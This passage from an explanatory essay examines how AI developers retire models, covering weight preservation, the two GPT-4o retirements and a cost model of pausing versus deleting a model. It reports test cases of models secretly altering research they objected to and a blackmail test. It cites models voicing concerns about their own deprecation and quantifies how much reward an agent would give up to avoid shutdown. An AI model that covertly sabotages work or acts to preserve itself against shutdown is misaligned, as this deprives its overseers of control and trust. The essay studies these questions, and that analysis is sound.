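Other kinds of misbehaviour have continued. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in simulated jobs. Some models changed research they objected to, in a few cases secretly. The researchers adjusted their scenarios to produce failures, so they advise against using the results to rank models.

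In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because incidents in cybersecurity tests had created new uncertainty, not because blackmail had returned. Anthropic kept the same rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

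Models still express views about being replaced. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave more priority than earlier ones to having a say, for instance by being consulted on its successor's development. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rated the deprecation of its weights its top concern. The post adds that such answers may only reflect what the model has read about how AIs feel. A request to be consulted is very different from blackmail, and an owner can easily grant it.

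### What Anthropic does with old models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve model weights, including those of models its staff use heavily. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it has about later models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who had become attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

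Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process. It said it was at peace with retiring but wanted somewhere to share its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a blog. Developers can still get access to the model on request. Anthropic chose it for this treatment partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for other models. Anthropic also accepts that a model's answers can be affected by the interview setting and by whether the model trusts the company.

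In December 2026, Anthropic's policy was still to retire models so that it had enough capacity for new ones. It gives at least 60 days' notice and hopes to make past models public again "at some point". Claude Opus 4, the model in the blackmail test, retired on 15 June 2026, thirteen months after its system card came out.

### GPT-4o's two retirements

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had grown attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style.

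When OpenAI (2026) announced the second retirement, it recalled that some of these users had needed more time to move their work to a new model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. A delay can make switching easier for the first group. A delay alone wouldn't have helped the second group, who valued the successor less than GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore kept GPT-4o for another six months and also made its newer models friendlier.

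OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure may understate demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. GPT-5.1, one of the friendlier replacements, was also short-lived. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

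Software developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027. OpenAI will remove GPT-5, the model that first replaced it, from the API a month earlier. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's shutdown date three months in advance, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. A developer complained about the short notice on OpenAI's forum in October. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Its retirement page includes no promise to preserve weights. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025), Mowshowitz said that Anthropic's promises went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies.

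### When switching off is only a pause

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within a day because it still had the weights. Switching off an incumbent is permanent only if the owner deletes its weights. Otherwise, the owner can bring it back by paying a restart cost, R.

Take the earlier example in which the incumbent is worth 1 a year and delays a successor worth 10 a year from year five to year six. Suppose now that the successor may fail altogether, whether or not the incumbent keeps running, and that the firm finds this out in year five. If the firm has switched off the incumbent and the successor then fails, the present value of its loss is

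- with the weights deleted: v/r
- with the weights stored: v(1 − e^(−5r))/r + Re^(−5r).

The first loss is all of the incumbent's future work, which is worth 20 at a discount rate of 5%. The second is five years of that work plus the discounted cost of restarting, R. At the same discount rate, this loss is about 5.2 if R is 1. If the successor succeeds, switching off the incumbent gains the firm 2.4. The table shows the highest chance of the successor failing at which the firm should still switch the incumbent off.

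| Discount rate | Weights deleted | Weights stored, R = 1 | Weights stored, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| 5% | 10.8% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 21.7% | 15.3% |
| 15% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 6.8% |

Storing the weights makes the most difference to a patient owner. At a discount rate of 1%, an owner who would have to delete the weights should switch the incumbent off only if the successor is almost certain to work, because a mistake would lose the incumbent's output for ever. If the owner can restart the incumbent at a cost of 1, a one in three chance that the successor fails is acceptable. At a discount rate of 15%, storage hardly changes the decision.

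Storage also helps when the owner only suspects that the incumbent is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it carries a hazard of 1% a year and an 80% chance that it is harmless. A year of study would settle which, and the successor arrives in five years regardless. At a discount rate of 1%, running the incumbent throughout is worth about −4.4, because of the expected harm to the successor's work. Switching it off for good is worth 0. Pausing it for a year, then restarting it at a cost of 1 if it proves harmless, is worth about 2.3. This assumes that researchers can study the model safely while it is paused. Stored weights can be stolen, so a dangerous model needs good security even when nobody is using it.

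Whether a shutdown is permanent may matter to the agent as well. In the model of seizing control, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% chance of shutdown per step. It would give up only about 30.5 if it were sure that its owner would restart it 100 steps after any shutdown and then leave it running. The same assurance has a larger effect on more patient agents. At a discount factor of 0.999, it reduces the figure from 908 to about 86.

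That works only if the agent believes the promise. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights, which makes a restart possible, but it has not promised to restart most of its models. Testers could add either promise to the fictional emails in the blackmail test to study whether it affects a model's behaviour.

### Keeping old models available

Anthropic gives four reasons to regret retiring a model. A model that expects replacement may behave dangerously, some users prefer the old model, researchers lose the chance to compare it with newer ones, and the model might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic calls the last reason the most speculative. Storing the weights helps with all four to some extent, but users and most outside researchers benefit only if the model is running.

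Most of the expense of keeping an old model comes from running it, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer. If Anthropic had kept the eight models it retired between January and November 2026 and continued to keep old models at the same pace, it would have 40 extra models to serve after five years, at about 40 times the cost of keeping one. OpenAI also says that retiring old models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use.

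In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion on LessWrong, readers questioned how large the costs had to be. One asked how OpenAI could offer around a hundred models if each added so much. Another suggested restarting old models from time to time. A third expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. Someone replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would need very little computing power, but conceded that it would cost more if the old software was hard to set up again. In that case R would probably rise over the years, and an owner who wanted to keep a restart cheap would have to maintain the software as well as the weights.
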